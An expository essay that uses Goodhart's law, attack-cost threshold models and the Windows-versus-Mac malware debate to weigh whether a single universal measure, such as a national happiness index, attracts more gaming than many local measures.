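# Why a single universal measure of the good attracts more attackers than many local measures

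## The claim and the attacker's calculation

A measure is a rule that turns facts about people, places or projects into a score that somebody uses to make decisions. Examples include gross domestic product per head, a school's average test result, and a population's mean answer when surveyors ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. People use a local measure to make decisions about only one place, group or purpose. A universal measure applies the same rule to all of them, so anyone who has the scores can rank everything on one scale. This is very useful to a charity deciding between clean water in one country and schooling in another.

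Even a fairly good universal measure can be gamed, meaning that someone raises a score without a matching rise in the good it stands for. This objection is separate from the usual one, that the measure leaves out something people care about. An attacker is anyone who gains from gaming, such as a school or city that wants a better score, a consultant who sells it a way to get one, or a government that pressures the keeper (the body that defines, computes and publishes the measure).

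According to the objection, more money, power and standing depend on a measure as more institutions adopt it. Finding a way to game the measure, though, takes about the same effort whether one town uses it or every country does, and an attacker only has to do it once. Past some level of adoption, gaming the measure becomes worth the effort, and people with the skill to do it turn up. If the same institutions had used many local measures, less would have depended on each, perhaps too little for anyone to bother gaming it. The reasoning comes from computer security, where specialists worry about monoculture, a population of machines that all run one design and so share its weaknesses.

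This argument depends on two assumptions that are often false. The first is that a trick that works on one local measure will not work on the next. The second is that fifty small keepers can each guard a measure as well as one large keeper can.

### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law from a later paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Manheim also thinks that the social scientist Donald Campbell had the idea first. Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator for decisions,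 the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. His version suits the case against universal measures better than Goodhart's sentence, which leaves out both attackers and how widely people use the measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together under the slogan.

- **Regressional.** If a score equals the true good plus random error, then whoever picks the highest scores picks partly for error, and the winners disappoint.
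- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of height in basketball: extra inches generally help a player, but at the far end of the range they tend to come with poorer coordination.
- **Causal.** The keeper acts on something that merely accompanies the good. Students at the front of a class tend to get better grades, and a teacher who moves the weakest students forward will probably just break the link.
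- **Adversarial.** Another party, with goals of its own, makes the relationship collapse.

The regressional, extremal and causal mechanisms would operate even if nobody tried to game the measure. They also don't depend directly on how much is at stake. A committee that awards scholarships by test score will pick some lucky test-takers whether the scholarship is worth a hundred pounds or a hundred thousand. Only the adversarial mechanism requires someone to decide that gaming the measure is worth the effort, so the argument about universal measures has to rest on that mechanism.

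The attack comes in two forms. In one, the attacker knows which measure the keeper will use and acts before the keeper applies it. Manheim and Garrabrant write the keeper's score as the keeper's goal plus some irrelevant quantity X. The attacker presents cases in which a high X goes with what the attacker wants. When the keeper selects high scores, the keeper is also selecting partly for high X, and so unknowingly helps the attacker. In the other form, the keeper pays people directly for high scores. The standard example is a story from colonial India, where British officials supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras.

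*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives some formal support to the idea that wider use of a measure brings more gaming. In its model, people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were scoring them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push their score above what that action would earn. An observer sees only the resulting score. As the stakes rise, the score becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. Showing the scores to additional observers can also make them less informative for the observers who already had them. In the adoption step, this means that a second ministry that takes up a measure may make it less informative for the first.

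The leading example in the slides for Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* is a person whose payoff is s times the observer's estimate of her, minus (x − η)²/γ for inflating her score x above her natural action η. Here s is the stake and γ is her gaming ability. Suppose the estimate rises by β for each extra point of score. The last point of inflation adds sβ to her payoff and subtracts 2(x − η)/γ, so she stops where x − η = sβγ/2. If the stake doubles and β stays fixed, the inflation doubles. Inflation makes scores less informative because γ differs between people. If everyone had the same γ, the observer could correct for inflation by subtracting the same amount from every score.

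*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a closely related model in which β is how strongly the decision responds to the score. In its example, a decision-maker who keeps re-estimating β from new data might settle at 0.7. She would do better to commit to about 0.6, even though the data she then collects would give an estimate of 0.75. Relying less on the score makes it more accurate because people game it less, and this gain outweighs the loss from underusing it. This approach reduces gaming without adding measures, but it requires a decision-maker who can keep to the lower β. A single authority can do that, but in a competitive market no bank will deliberately underuse credit scores, because it would do worse than banks that use them fully.

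The size of an attacker's profit is a poor guide to how much harm the gaming does. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. When enormous gaps are rare but not negligible, pushing the measure hard can damage the goal. A competent attacker would also look for those gaps first.

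### Gaming and correlated failure

A universal measure can also fail without an attacker. If a wellbeing index undercounts chronic pain, every health ministry that relies on it will underfund pain clinics at the same time. This is correlated failure, in which one error harms everyone who uses the measure.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can do damage without an unusual event like a blight striking a single crop. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and no candidate games the process. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that ranks them more accurately. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which both firms rationally choose the algorithm and yet hire worse people on average than if both had used their own judgement. This happens because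 the firm that hires second from the shared ranking takes the next name on a list whose mistakes are already fixed, while a fresh ranking would have brought new information.

Gaming differs from correlated failure in that it would stop if nobody stood to gain from a false score. The two also need different remedies, and some remedies for one make the other worse. If a keeper publishes its full formula and data, outside critics can find honest mistakes, but attackers can also find ways to exploit the measure. Evidence that a universal measure misled everybody at once therefore doesn't by itself support the claim about attackers. The two problems often occur together, though, because an attacker may well be the first to notice a shared error and will have no reason to report it.

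### The threshold

An attacker motivated by money must expect to gain more than the attack costs. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a technical report from Microsoft Research, uses this condition to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite careless security. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that customer's bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so an attack that looks easy in a single case never happens at scale.

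The same condition gives a simple model of measures. Let S be the stake, p the chance that an attempt at gaming succeeds, and c the attack cost, which should include the expected penalty for getting caught. With one universal measure, an attacker goes ahead if

pS > c.

Now divide the same stake equally among n local measures, each with its own weakness and each costing c to game. An attacker goes after any one of them only if

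pS/n > c, which is the same as n < pS/c.

As an invented example, suppose the total stake is 100 million, and an attack on any one measure costs 2 million and has a one in five chance of success. Attacking a single universal measure then has an expected gain of 20 million, well above the cost. If the stake is split equally among five local measures, the expected gain is 4 million each, so all five are still worth attacking. With fifty, it falls to 0.4 million each, which is less than an attack costs. The threshold is n = 10, where expected gain equals cost.

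Splitting one measure into fewer than ten reduces the attacker's profit but doesn't stop the attack. With five local measures, gaming all of them costs 10 million instead of 2 million, and the expected profit drops from 18 million to 10 million, so all five are still worth attacking. A reform that replaced one index with five could therefore leave the public no better protected.

The threshold exists only because c is a fixed sum that the attacker must spend before getting anything. In Frankel and Kartik's models, the first small bit of inflation takes almost no effort or money, so dividing the stake by fifty would reduce the gaming of each measure but not end it. Real measures face both kinds of gaming. A school can drill its pupils a little harder while spending almost nothing, whereas bribing the statistical office requires a large sum up front. Local measures might prevent the second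 kind entirely by making it unprofitable.

The model also assumes that a successful attacker takes the whole stake, which is rare. If the attacker can capture only a tenth of it, the expected gain from attacking the universal measure is 2 million, which is already at the threshold. The model also assumes equal shares. If one of the fifty places is a capital city and 30 million of the 100 million depends on its measure, the expected gain there is 6 million, and the attacker targets the capital. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) makes the corresponding point about computer crime, that an attacker who must spend effort on each victim needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few of them.

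### Transfer, split defence and free entry

Suppose next that a trick that works on one measure also works, with small changes, on others. Transfer is the degree to which this happens. Herley distinguishes attacks that demand effort for each user from scalable ones, whose cost hardly depends on the number of users attacked. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, which reports on his work, notes that sending ten million fraudulent emails costs barely more than sending five million. When rewards grow in proportion to the number of users attacked and costs grow more slowly, he told the site, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

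If each reuse costs 5 per cent of c, or 0.1 million, gaming all fifty local measures costs 2 million for the first and 4.9 million for the other forty-nine. The total of 6.9 million is less than the expected return of 20 million, so the attack pays again. The threshold rises from ten measures to 181, and even that understates the problem if the trick works either everywhere or nowhere, because the attacker can then try it in one place and roll it out only after a success. The attacker would spend the 4.9 million only one time in five, which lowers the expected total cost to just under 3 million. If fifty towns each devise their own happiness survey but all send it to residents by post with the same weak check on who fills it in, an attacker can game the fifty surveys almost as if they were one.

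Another difficulty is that the threshold treats c as a constant, when attack cost depends largely on what the keeper spends on audits, sampling and investigation. If attack cost is proportional to that spending, and a fixed budget has to cover all n measures equally, each measure costs c/n to game. The attacker's condition becomes pS/n > c/n, and the n cancels. With fifty measures, for example, the prize for gaming each one and the cost of doing so both fall to a fiftieth of what they were.

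This result depends on attack cost being proportional to defence spending, which may not hold. If defence has diminishing returns, so that attack cost rises with the square root of spending, each of n keepers retains more than its share of protection. Division still helps, but the threshold rises to 100 measures. If defence needs scale, because half an audit team catches nothing, division reduces attack cost faster than it reduces the prize, and local measures become the better target. Determining which of these holds requires evidence about auditing, not just general reasoning about monoculture.

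The figures below are in millions and are for an attacker who games every measure. Protection is strictly proportional to the defence budget, which is shown in the last column.

| Number of measures | Expected gain from each | Total profit, no transfer | Total profit, each reuse at 5% of c | Total profit, defence budget split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 17.6 | 18 |
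| 10 | 2 | 0 | 17.1 | 18 |
| 50 | 0.4 | −80 | 13.1 | 18 |

So far we have considered only one attacker. If anyone can attack, profits draw in others. *A Profitless Endeavor*, an economic study of phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up their passwords), compares phishing to grazing on common land. Each newcomer takes a share of a limited resource, and the number of phishers settles only when the average phisher earns no more than he could doing something else.

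Suppose all attackers rely on the same weakness, which has a one in five chance of working, and divide the winnings. The universal measure then offers an expected prize of 20 million, enough to support ten attackers at 2 million an attempt. Five local measures offer 4 million each and support two attackers apiece, while ten measures support one apiece, so the total is ten in both cases. With more than ten measures, the expected prize on each is less than the cost of an attempt, and nobody enters. Under these assumptions, a universal measure attracts no more attackers than five or ten local ones, and attackers spend the same 20 million in total. But with a universal measure, all ten attackers target the same keeper.

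The claim that a universal measure attracts more attackers does hold if attackers look for different weaknesses and succeed or fail independently, because a second attacker may then succeed where the first failed. With the same figures, about forty-nine attackers enter against the universal measure, forty against five local measures, and ten against ten local measures. A measure should therefore attract many attackers if it is complicated and has many separate weaknesses, but not if it is simple and has a single flaw.

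### Three kinds of metric pluralism

Metric pluralism, the use of several measures of the same good, can mean separate measures for separate places, several measures combined in one decision, or a choice among measures. An attacker's calculation is different in each case. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use the two rival entrance tests for American universities, the SAT and the ACT, to show how differently applicants will behave under different rules. They doubt that "one big target" is a good reason to reject a shared algorithm.

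If half of all colleges accept only the SAT and half only the ACT, the tests are separate measures, each with half the stake, and the threshold model applies directly. But no one can then rank an applicant from one pool against an applicant from the other without converting their scores, and an official conversion table would create a universal measure again.

A college could instead require a good result on both measures. The full stake remains, but the attacker now has to beat two tests. This doubles the cost to 4 million and, if the tests' weaknesses are independent, cuts the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.04. The expected gain is then also 4 million, so the attacker only breaks even. A third measure lowers the expected gain to 0.8million and raises the cost to 6 million. Two combined measures therefore bring the attacker to break-even, which would take ten separate ones. Combining measures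 may also offer some protection because, according to Manheim, different measures tend to call for different behaviour, so gaming one can get in the way of gaming another.

He also warns that extra measures achieve little if attackers can exploit all of them in the same way. Testing students in more subjects, for example, does nothing about students who cheat on tests. In the model, gaming two measures that share a weakness costs 2.1 million and offers the full 20 million. Much also depends on how the decision combines the measures. If it uses an average, the attacker need not beat every measure and may do well enough by greatly inflating one score. The entire stake also depends on that average, which is a single published number. An average preserves comparability because it is itself a universal measure, with more parts.

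In the remaining arrangement, the party being measured chooses which score counts, as when every college accepts either of two tests. Hedden and Raghavan class this as a monoculture, despite the two tests, because all applicants compete in one pool. This arrangement suits an attacker best because she needs to game only the easiest measure, and adding a measure can make her task easier but never harder. She may not need to game anything, because measure shopping, or choosing whichever measure gives the most favourable score, raises her score on average even when every measure is unbiased. Each measure contains some random error, and she keeps the luckiest result. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the best of two scores exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, the best of three by 0.85, and the best of five by 1.16.

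## National happiness indexes as policy targets

Economists' most direct case against a single measure concerns national happiness. A national happiness index is, at its simplest, the average answer a representative sample of people give to a survey question such as "Taken overall, how satisfied are you with the life you lead?" Bhutan adopted happiness as a national aim decades ago. According to the World Happiness Report, an annual international comparison, Bhutan also sponsored the July 2011 resolution in which the United Nations General Assembly invited governments to give happiness more weight.

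Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, accept that happiness surveys work well as long as nothing depends on them. People who report high satisfaction smile more, stay healthier and are less likely to kill themselves, and passing influences such as the weather cancel out in a large sample. But once a government makes the index its main goal, citizens have a reason to misreport their happiness, and the government has a reason to manipulate the result. Frey and Gallus think this would spoil even an index that had been accurate until then, so their argument rests on the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

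### Strategic answers

Frey and Gallus give the example of a left-wing voter under a right-wing government who understates her happiness to show her disapproval, while a right-wing neighbour overstates theirs. Nobody can observe how happy either really is, so neither risks anything by lying except perhaps some guilt. Frey and Gallus don't predict which way the index will move, because that depends on the size of the two camps and how much each exaggerates.

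Suppose, to use invented figures, that the government's supporters overstate their happiness by half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 and its opponents understate theirs by half a point. If 55 per cent of people support the government, the index is 0.05 too high. If support falls to 45 per cent, the index drops by 0.1 although nobody's life has changed. Real changes in national happiness are also small. American data suggest that a rise of five percentage points in unemployment, together with a 5 per cent fall in incomes, would lower the national average by only about 0.06. An index with this much partisan bias would partly measure approval of the government.

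People might also lie for money. Frey and Stutzer (2012), in *The use of happiness research for public policy*, imagine a central government that sends more money to regions with low scores, which gives residents a reason to understate their happiness. But in a national sample of 10,000, one person who answers 3 instead of 8 lowers the average by only 0.0005, and nobody would bother to lie for that. The left-wing voter must be answering to express a view, as people do when they vote. Strategic answers would work only if somebody organised them, for instance a regional newspaper that urged its readers to answer "zero" if an interviewer called.

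Local indexes are easier to distort this way. If fifty regions each survey 200 people, the same lie moves a regional average by 0.025, fifty times as much as it moves the national average, and a campaign has far fewer people to persuade. A region could protect itself by surveying as many people as the national survey did, but if all fifty did so, their surveys would cost about fifty times as much as the one they replaced.

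There is some evidence that politics affects the answers. Mandel and Omorogbe (2014), in *Political Differences in Past, Present, and Future Life Satisfaction*, used representative American samples from five years between 2002 and 2010. People reported more satisfaction when their own party held the presidency, and Republicans reacted more strongly than Democrats. Frey and Gallus would expect this pattern, but people may simply have been happier when their side was in power.

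Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025), in *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding*, studied American polling from 2008 to 2018 and found that party loyalty influenced answers about the national economy more than answers about the respondent's own finances. That is mildly reassuring, since life-satisfaction questions are also about the respondent's own life. Like Mandel and Omorogbe, they can't separate people who misreport to support their party from people who sincerely share its view. They also argue that survey measures track the public's welfare better when people have not yet politicised them. A government that made happiness its official goal might politicise the surveys that measure it.

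Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether people misreport their happiness to influence policy, in which researchers would tell some respondents that their scores will decide a policy and tell others nothing. In the closest experiment, *Incentives in Surveys*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2019) paid participants under the "Bayesian truth serum", a rule that rewards answers which turn out to be more common than the participants collectively predicted. The payments made no difference in an ordinary survey, which suggests that people answer such questions reasonably well without a reward. When the researchers biased the answers by setting defaults, the payments reduced the bias in the wellbeing questions because participants made more effort. But no participant stood to gain from a false answer, so the experiment provides evidence about carelessness and very little about strategic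 answering. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, a 2025 preprint, raises the possibility that some people reported zero satisfaction to Britain's Office for National Statistics in order to influence policy, but offers no evidence that they did.

### How a government could raise the index

In *Political economy of happiness* (2013), Frey and Gallus worry more about governments manipulating a happiness index than about citizens doing so. They point out that a government confident of re-election has no need to manipulate the index. One that fears defeat can either improve people's lives, for example by reducing unemployment, or manipulate the index. Voters ordinarily judge a government on many things, from schools to foreign policy. If a happiness index replaces all of these as the test of success, re-election depends on that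 one number, so the reward for manipulating it is larger than for any of the older statistics.

Frey and Gallus list the methods roughly in the order of a survey's stages. Before any interviews, the government can try to lift the public mood through the media. They expect this to fail often, since people know whether they have lost their jobs, but they think it is more likely to work where the state controls the press.

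The government can then design the questionnaire to its advantage, and there is good evidence of how much it could gain. Throughout 2008 the polling company Gallup asked Americans a few questions about politics before asking them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. From January 2009 it put the political questions to only a random half of each night's sample, and the people who were asked them seemed to rate their lives lower. Gallup re-estimated the 2008 average at 6.8 instead of 6.5, which raised the share of Americans it classed as "thriving" from 45.1 to 48.9 per cent. Gallup had not tried to cheat, but a government that quietly moved the political questions to the end of its survey might gain 0.3 points, five times what the country would lose in the downturn described above. In randomised British experiments, people also reported very different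 levels of wellbeing depending on whether the possible answers ran down the page or across it. Frey and Gallus add that the government could hold its survey in spring, or on Valentine's Day.

A government can also choose whose happiness to count. Statisticians have not settled on which population to include, so a government could leave out prisoners, immigrants or the mentally ill and include visitors.

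Some of the people in the sample won't respond, and the government can decide which of them to pursue. It might send reminders to comfortable suburbs and none to districts with high unemployment. Suppose that half the population lives in places with an average score of 8 and half in places with an average of 6. With equal response rates, the index is 7. If reminders raise the response rate to 80 per cent in the happier places while it stays at 50 per cent in the others, the index rises to 7.23, even though every answer is genuine. Statisticians can correct for this by giving each district its proper weight, but only if they know which characteristics matter. *Conclusions Regarding Cross-Group Differences in Happiness Depend on Difficulty of Reaching Respondents* (Heffetz and Rabin, 2013) analysed an American survey that recorded the number of calls needed to reach each person. Women were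 happier than men among people who were easy to reach, but less happy than men among people who were hard to reach. A government could therefore change which sex appears happier by deciding how many times to call.

Once the answers are in, the government can throw out the lowest as "outliers" from people who weren't taking the survey seriously. It could then easily move on to deleting or inventing responses. Frey and Stutzer mention that if an index has several parts, the government can also adjust their weights.

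If all this fails, the government can make a different index the leading one. It might switch from life satisfaction to the share of the day that people spend in an unpleasant state, or to a measure based on brain scans or blood pressure. In *Happiness and Public Choice*, Frey and Stutzer (2010) expect governments and pressure groups to pick whichever indicator suits them and to create new ones when none does.

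Only some of these methods affect other surveys. Propaganda that cheers people up will raise the score in every survey they answer, including an independent one. Leaving out prisoners or moving the political questions raises only the official score, so a private pollster who still surveys the old way has a chance of exposing the manipulation.

### Outside checks on a subjective score

Frey and Gallus think a happiness index is easier to manipulate than national income because nobody can trace the results back to "an observable underlying truth". They are right about one person's answer, since no auditor could show that a woman who answered 4 was really a 7. But an index averages the answers of thousands of people, and that average can be compared with several other things.

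The simplest check on a happiness survey is another survey. Frey and Stutzer note that happiness surveys are cheap, so critics can easily repeat one that looks rigged, although rival parties can just as easily produce their own and confuse everybody. Other answers from the same people can also help check their reported happiness. To correct its 2008 figures, Gallup predicted each person's rating on the life-evaluation ladder from answers about standard of living and background facts such as region and party. When its analysts tried the method on people whose actual ratings they had, the predictions came close, especially for monthly averages. Differences between countries are also partly predictable. The World Happiness Report (2020) explains them with six variables: income per head, social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and absence of corruption.

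A country couldn't jump from 5 to 7 in a year without attracting attention, but a false rise of 0.2 might fall within the ordinary error of the prediction, and a government would need only a rise of that size to claim success. A government that had found a new way to make people happier would also produce a rise that the six variables couldn't explain, so from outside it would look much like a government that had stopped interviewing prisoners. A second survey doesn't help much against partisan answers either, because a voter who wants to embarrass the government has no reason to be honest with a private pollster whose results will be in the newspapers.

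Governments can also manipulate statistics that outsiders are able to check, as examples from Frey and his co-authors show. Frey and Gallus cite a report that inflation in Argentina was close to 24 per cent when the official figure was 9.7. In Britain in the 1980s, the headline unemployment figure counted people who claimed benefits, so the government lowered the figure whenever it restricted the right to claim. Frey and Stutzer quote the finding that all but one of the many changes lowered the figure. Outsiders noticed in both cases because they could record prices or count jobless people themselves. They could not measure happiness that way, so small manipulations of a happiness index would probably last longer.

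### Many indicators from one government

Frey and Gallus recommend that governments use many indicators together, including national income, unemployment, inflation, the distribution of income and the United Nations' Human Development Index. They argue that politicians will find it harder to manipulate many indicators than one, and that observers will more easily detect distortions, for instance when one indicator moves away from the rest.

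Whether several measures are harder to manipulate than one depends on the method. Leaving prisoners out of a happiness survey does not change the inflation figure, so a government would need a separate scheme for each. But a minister who can appoint or dismiss the head of the statistical office can put pressure on every figure the office produces, and most of the effort is needed only once. Frey and Gallus observe that the bodies that construct happiness indexes tend to be close to the government, sometimes in the prime minister's own office.

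The countries in their examples also had plenty of indicators already. Greece and Italy published figures for growth, prices and employment alongside the deficits they disguised to qualify for the European monetary union. The other figures didn't prevent this, because admission depended on deficits and debt. Having many indicators deters manipulation only if the rewards are spread among them, and publishing more indicators doesn't spread the rewards if votes or treaty terms still depend on one.

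The argument about detection is stronger, provided that someone other than the government compiles some of the indicators. Frey came to accept this condition in a chapter on development. In *Happiness and Public Policies*, he wants trade unions, environmental groups and others to publish their own happiness indexes in competition with the official one. He doubts that an independent statistical office would be enough, because even formally independent central banks have given in to governments. He also expects some academics to keep quiet for fear of losing research money.

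The rivals are potential attackers too. A trade union that wants shorter hours would welcome an index that shows workers are miserable. Frey answers that each group would have to defend its index in public. That may offer some protection, but it leaves voters to judge disputes about sampling and weights. An audit measure that nobody gains from seems more useful, just as a second test with no reward attached can expose inflated school results. For example, a university might ask the same life-satisfaction question every year, publish its method in advance and have no part in any policy that depends on the answer.

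### A misleading index under an honest government

A happiness index could fail as a policy target even if people answer honestly. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, by Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and Kimball, starts from the possibility that people's answers give too little weight to some things they care about. When researchers offered people hypothetical choices, more people chose the higher-income option than expected it to make them happier or more satisfied. This suggests that answers to a single happiness question understate the value of what money buys, though whether one question can represent wellbeing at all is disputed.

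If an index undervalues some parts of wellbeing, this may not matter much while nobody uses it as a target, because good jobs, health and satisfaction tend to go together. But a government that sets out to maximise the score on a limited budget will favour whatever raises reported satisfaction cheaply and neglect whatever the survey question undervalues. If people's answers give too little weight to the future and to foreigners, for instance, it will spend too little on education and overseas aid. With each budget, the score rises and becomes a worse guide to wellbeing, even if every official means well. According to the four economists, ruling this out would require being sure that the score could never rise while overall wellbeing fell.

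This supports pluralism even if nobody attacks the indexes, because countries that used differently weighted indexes would at least neglect different things. But Benjamin and his co-authors see promise in a more comprehensive index that combines many questions. The better it worked, the more reason governments would have to adopt it, and the more an attacker could gain by manipulating it.

### Bhutan's index and the OECD's dashboard

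Bhutan has the best-known index of this broader kind. Its Gross National Happiness index covers 33 indicators in nine domains, including health, education, living standards, time use and community vitality. Each indicator has a sufficiency threshold, and anything a person has above it adds nothing to the score. A government therefore can't offset widespread illness in the index by making the rich richer.

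Thresholds also show a government where small improvements would raise the index's single published number. If the threshold for sleep were eight hours, the government could raise the index by helping people who slept for seven hours and fifty minutes, but not by getting someone from four hours to six. Whoever maintains the index could raise it even more by lowering a threshold that many people narrowly missed. And because the index assesses each person across all the domains, the same respondents supply the answers for all 33 indicators, so a sample that left out the unhappiest districts would improve many of them at once.

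Figures in Emerging Europe's *Beyond the bottom line*, a sceptical article from 2026, show how hard it is to interpret a divergence between a happiness index and other measures. Between 2010 and 2022 Bhutan's index rose from 0.743 to 0.781, while youth unemployment climbed to about 29 per cent. Close to a tenth of all Bhutanese now live abroad. Frey and Gallus's advice would be to investigate, but the article reports no manipulation, and none is needed to explain the figures. An index with 33 parts can rise because health and schooling have improved, even as young people fail to find work.

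The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, offers a looser arrangement. *Determinants of well-being* (2024) lists the eleven dimensions of the OECD's Better Life Index, which include income, housing, health, civic engagement, safety and satisfaction with life. The OECD also keeps a larger set of more than 80 indicators on three dashboards, which show them side by side without adding them up, so there is no overall score to attack. But without an overall score, a country with better housing and worse safety than its neighbour can't be ranked above or below it.

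A government can game a dashboard by choosing which indicators to publicize. Suppose that nothing real has changed in a year and that 80 independent indicators have moved only by random error. About 40 will have improved, and the best will on average show a gain of 2.4 standard deviations. Ministers can publicize that one without falsifying anything. They could prevent this by naming in advance five indicators for voters to judge them on, but then the whole incentive to manipulate would fall on those five. An OECD dashboard does have one advantage over a national one, which is that no single government can change its definitions.

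### Low stakes and the shortage of cases

Confirmed cases of a government rigging a happiness index are hard to find. In 2013 the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, published a survey that found Chinese families happy. *China Reduced to World's Happiest Country* (China Digital Times, 2013) treated the finding with obvious disbelief, but that is only a suspicion about one survey. Frey and his co-authors take their examples of manipulation from inflation, unemployment and deficit figures, and they acknowledge that little research exists on how much governments manipulate even those.

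Part of the reason national happiness indexes have attracted little tampering must be that hardly anything has depended on them. New Zealand presented the first Wellbeing Budget in 2019, and in 2024 a new finance minister abandoned the idea, calling it "marketing". The 60 or so indicators behind it are still published. Britain's statistical office tracks 59 measures of national wellbeing, but Emerging Europe points out that chancellors are judged against official forecasts of GDP, and that no equivalent body forecasts life satisfaction. Even Bhutan's government now plans to increase GDP tenfold by 2050. An official who falsified a happiness survey in any of these countries would risk a scandal for little gain. Governments cared more about the World Bank's ranking of business climates, and World Bank staff did alter the data behind it.

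Low stakes explain the lack of outright fraud better than the lack of evidence for subtler methods. Changing the order of questions takes almost no effort, so it could be worthwhile even when the stakes are low, and it would leave little trace. Answering strategically is also easy, but most people have probably never heard of their country's happiness index and have no reason to try to influence it. We can't tell from the present evidence whether Frey and Gallus are wrong about how people would behave or whether no government has yet created the conditions they describe.

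Britain might eventually provide a test. In March 2026 Zack Polanski, the leader of the Green Party, said that a Green government would drop its targets for GDP and judge itself by mental health, public services and community cohesion. His party polls at about 14 per cent, so this may never happen. If it did, observers could look for small revisions to the surveys, each with a respectable technical justification, and check whether nearly all of them raised the score.

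## Malware for Windows and for the Mac

The security argument against monoculture began as a complaint about Microsoft. In 2002 Windows made up 94 per cent of the client software sold to American consumers. The next year *CyberInsecurity*, a paper by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), argued that a society takes a great risk when nearly all its computers run one operating system. The Nimda and Slammer worms had recently attacked millions of machines, spreading so fast because almost every computer they reached had the same flaws. Spare computers help a hospital when one breaks down at random, but not when a worm can reach them all. The paper called for a rule that no operating system could run more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. It was published by a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft for years, although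 the association said the seven had reached their conclusions independently.

Geer and his co-authors compared computer users to farmers, who grow more than one crop so that a single blight can't ruin them. *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) describes a well-known case from 1970, when more than 70 per cent of American farmers grew the same high-yield variety of corn. A blight to which that variety was unusually vulnerable destroyed more than 15 per cent of North America's crop.

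The corn blight is an example of correlated failure, but it doesn't show that a monoculture attracts attackers. A fungus doesn't choose its target, though a strain that can infect the most common variety will spread further than one that can't. The 2003 report was also mostly about how much damage an attack would do once launched, and less about why attackers choose one target over another.

### O'Donnell's threshold

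O'Donnell (2008) argued that criminals wrote so little malware (malicious software) for the Mac because they could make more money elsewhere. Many Mac owners believed the reason was that Apple's system was harder to break into. But according to TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011), researchers demonstrated new flaws in it at an annual hacking contest in 2009, 2010 and 2011. Criminals could presumably have found such flaws too.

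In his model every computer is worth the same amount, v, to an attacker. A fraction f of computers run Windows and the rest are Macs. All the Windows machines have antivirus software that stops 80 per cent of attacks, and none of the Macs have any. An attacker can therefore expect 0.2fv from Windows and (1 − f)v from the Mac. The v cancels, and the two targets pay equally well when

0.2f = 1 − f,

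which gives f = 5/6. Attackers should leave Macs alone until they make up a sixth of all computers, or about 17 per cent.

In the threshold model described earlier, an attacker weighs a prize against the effort of winning it. O'Donnell's attacker instead compares two prizes that take the same effort to pursue, so the Mac's safety depends on how much attackers can gain from Windows. If antivirus software stopped 90 per cent of attacks on Windows, the threshold would fall to a Mac share of 9 per cent, and Mac owners would be in more danger although their own machines had not changed. Similarly, suppose that a national wellbeing index and one city's own index are equally easy to game, but much more money depends on the national one. Consultants who sell ways to raise scores will work on the national index until its keeper tightens the audits, and then they may earn more from the city's index.

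### The Flashback infection

In April 2012, malware called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs. *Musings* in ;login: (2012) put the Mac's market share at about 11 per cent, so by O'Donnell's calculation Mac users should have been safe for a while longer.

O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software had become more effective than he had assumed, according to an article by Andy Greenberg carried by MacSurfer. If the software stops a fraction a of attacks on Windows, the Mac becomes the better target once its share passes (1 − a)/(2 − a). That threshold is 11 per cent when a is about 88 per cent, so the model fits Flashback if antivirus software was stopping about that fraction of attacks.

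But 88 per cent is the figure that makes the answer come out right, not a measurement, and adjusting *a* between 0 and 1 can fit the model to an outbreak at any Mac share below a half. Separate estimates of *a* vary too widely to help. Greenberg used a laboratory test from March 2012, in which the worst antivirus product detected 93.1 per cent of malware and the best 99.7 per cent. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, cite an older study in which antivirus software stopped only 62 per cent at first exposure.

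| Attacks on Windows that antivirus stops | Basis for the figure | Mac share at which Macs become the better target |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | Older study, at first exposure | 27.5% |
| 80% | O'Donnell's assumption | 16.7% |
| 88% | Chosen to fit Flashback | 10.7% |
| 93% | Worst product in the 2012 test | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | Best product in the 2012 test | 0.3% |

Greenberg thought the 6.5 per cent threshold explained Flashback, since Apple had passed it years before. But why the attack came years after Apple passed the threshold still needs to be explained.

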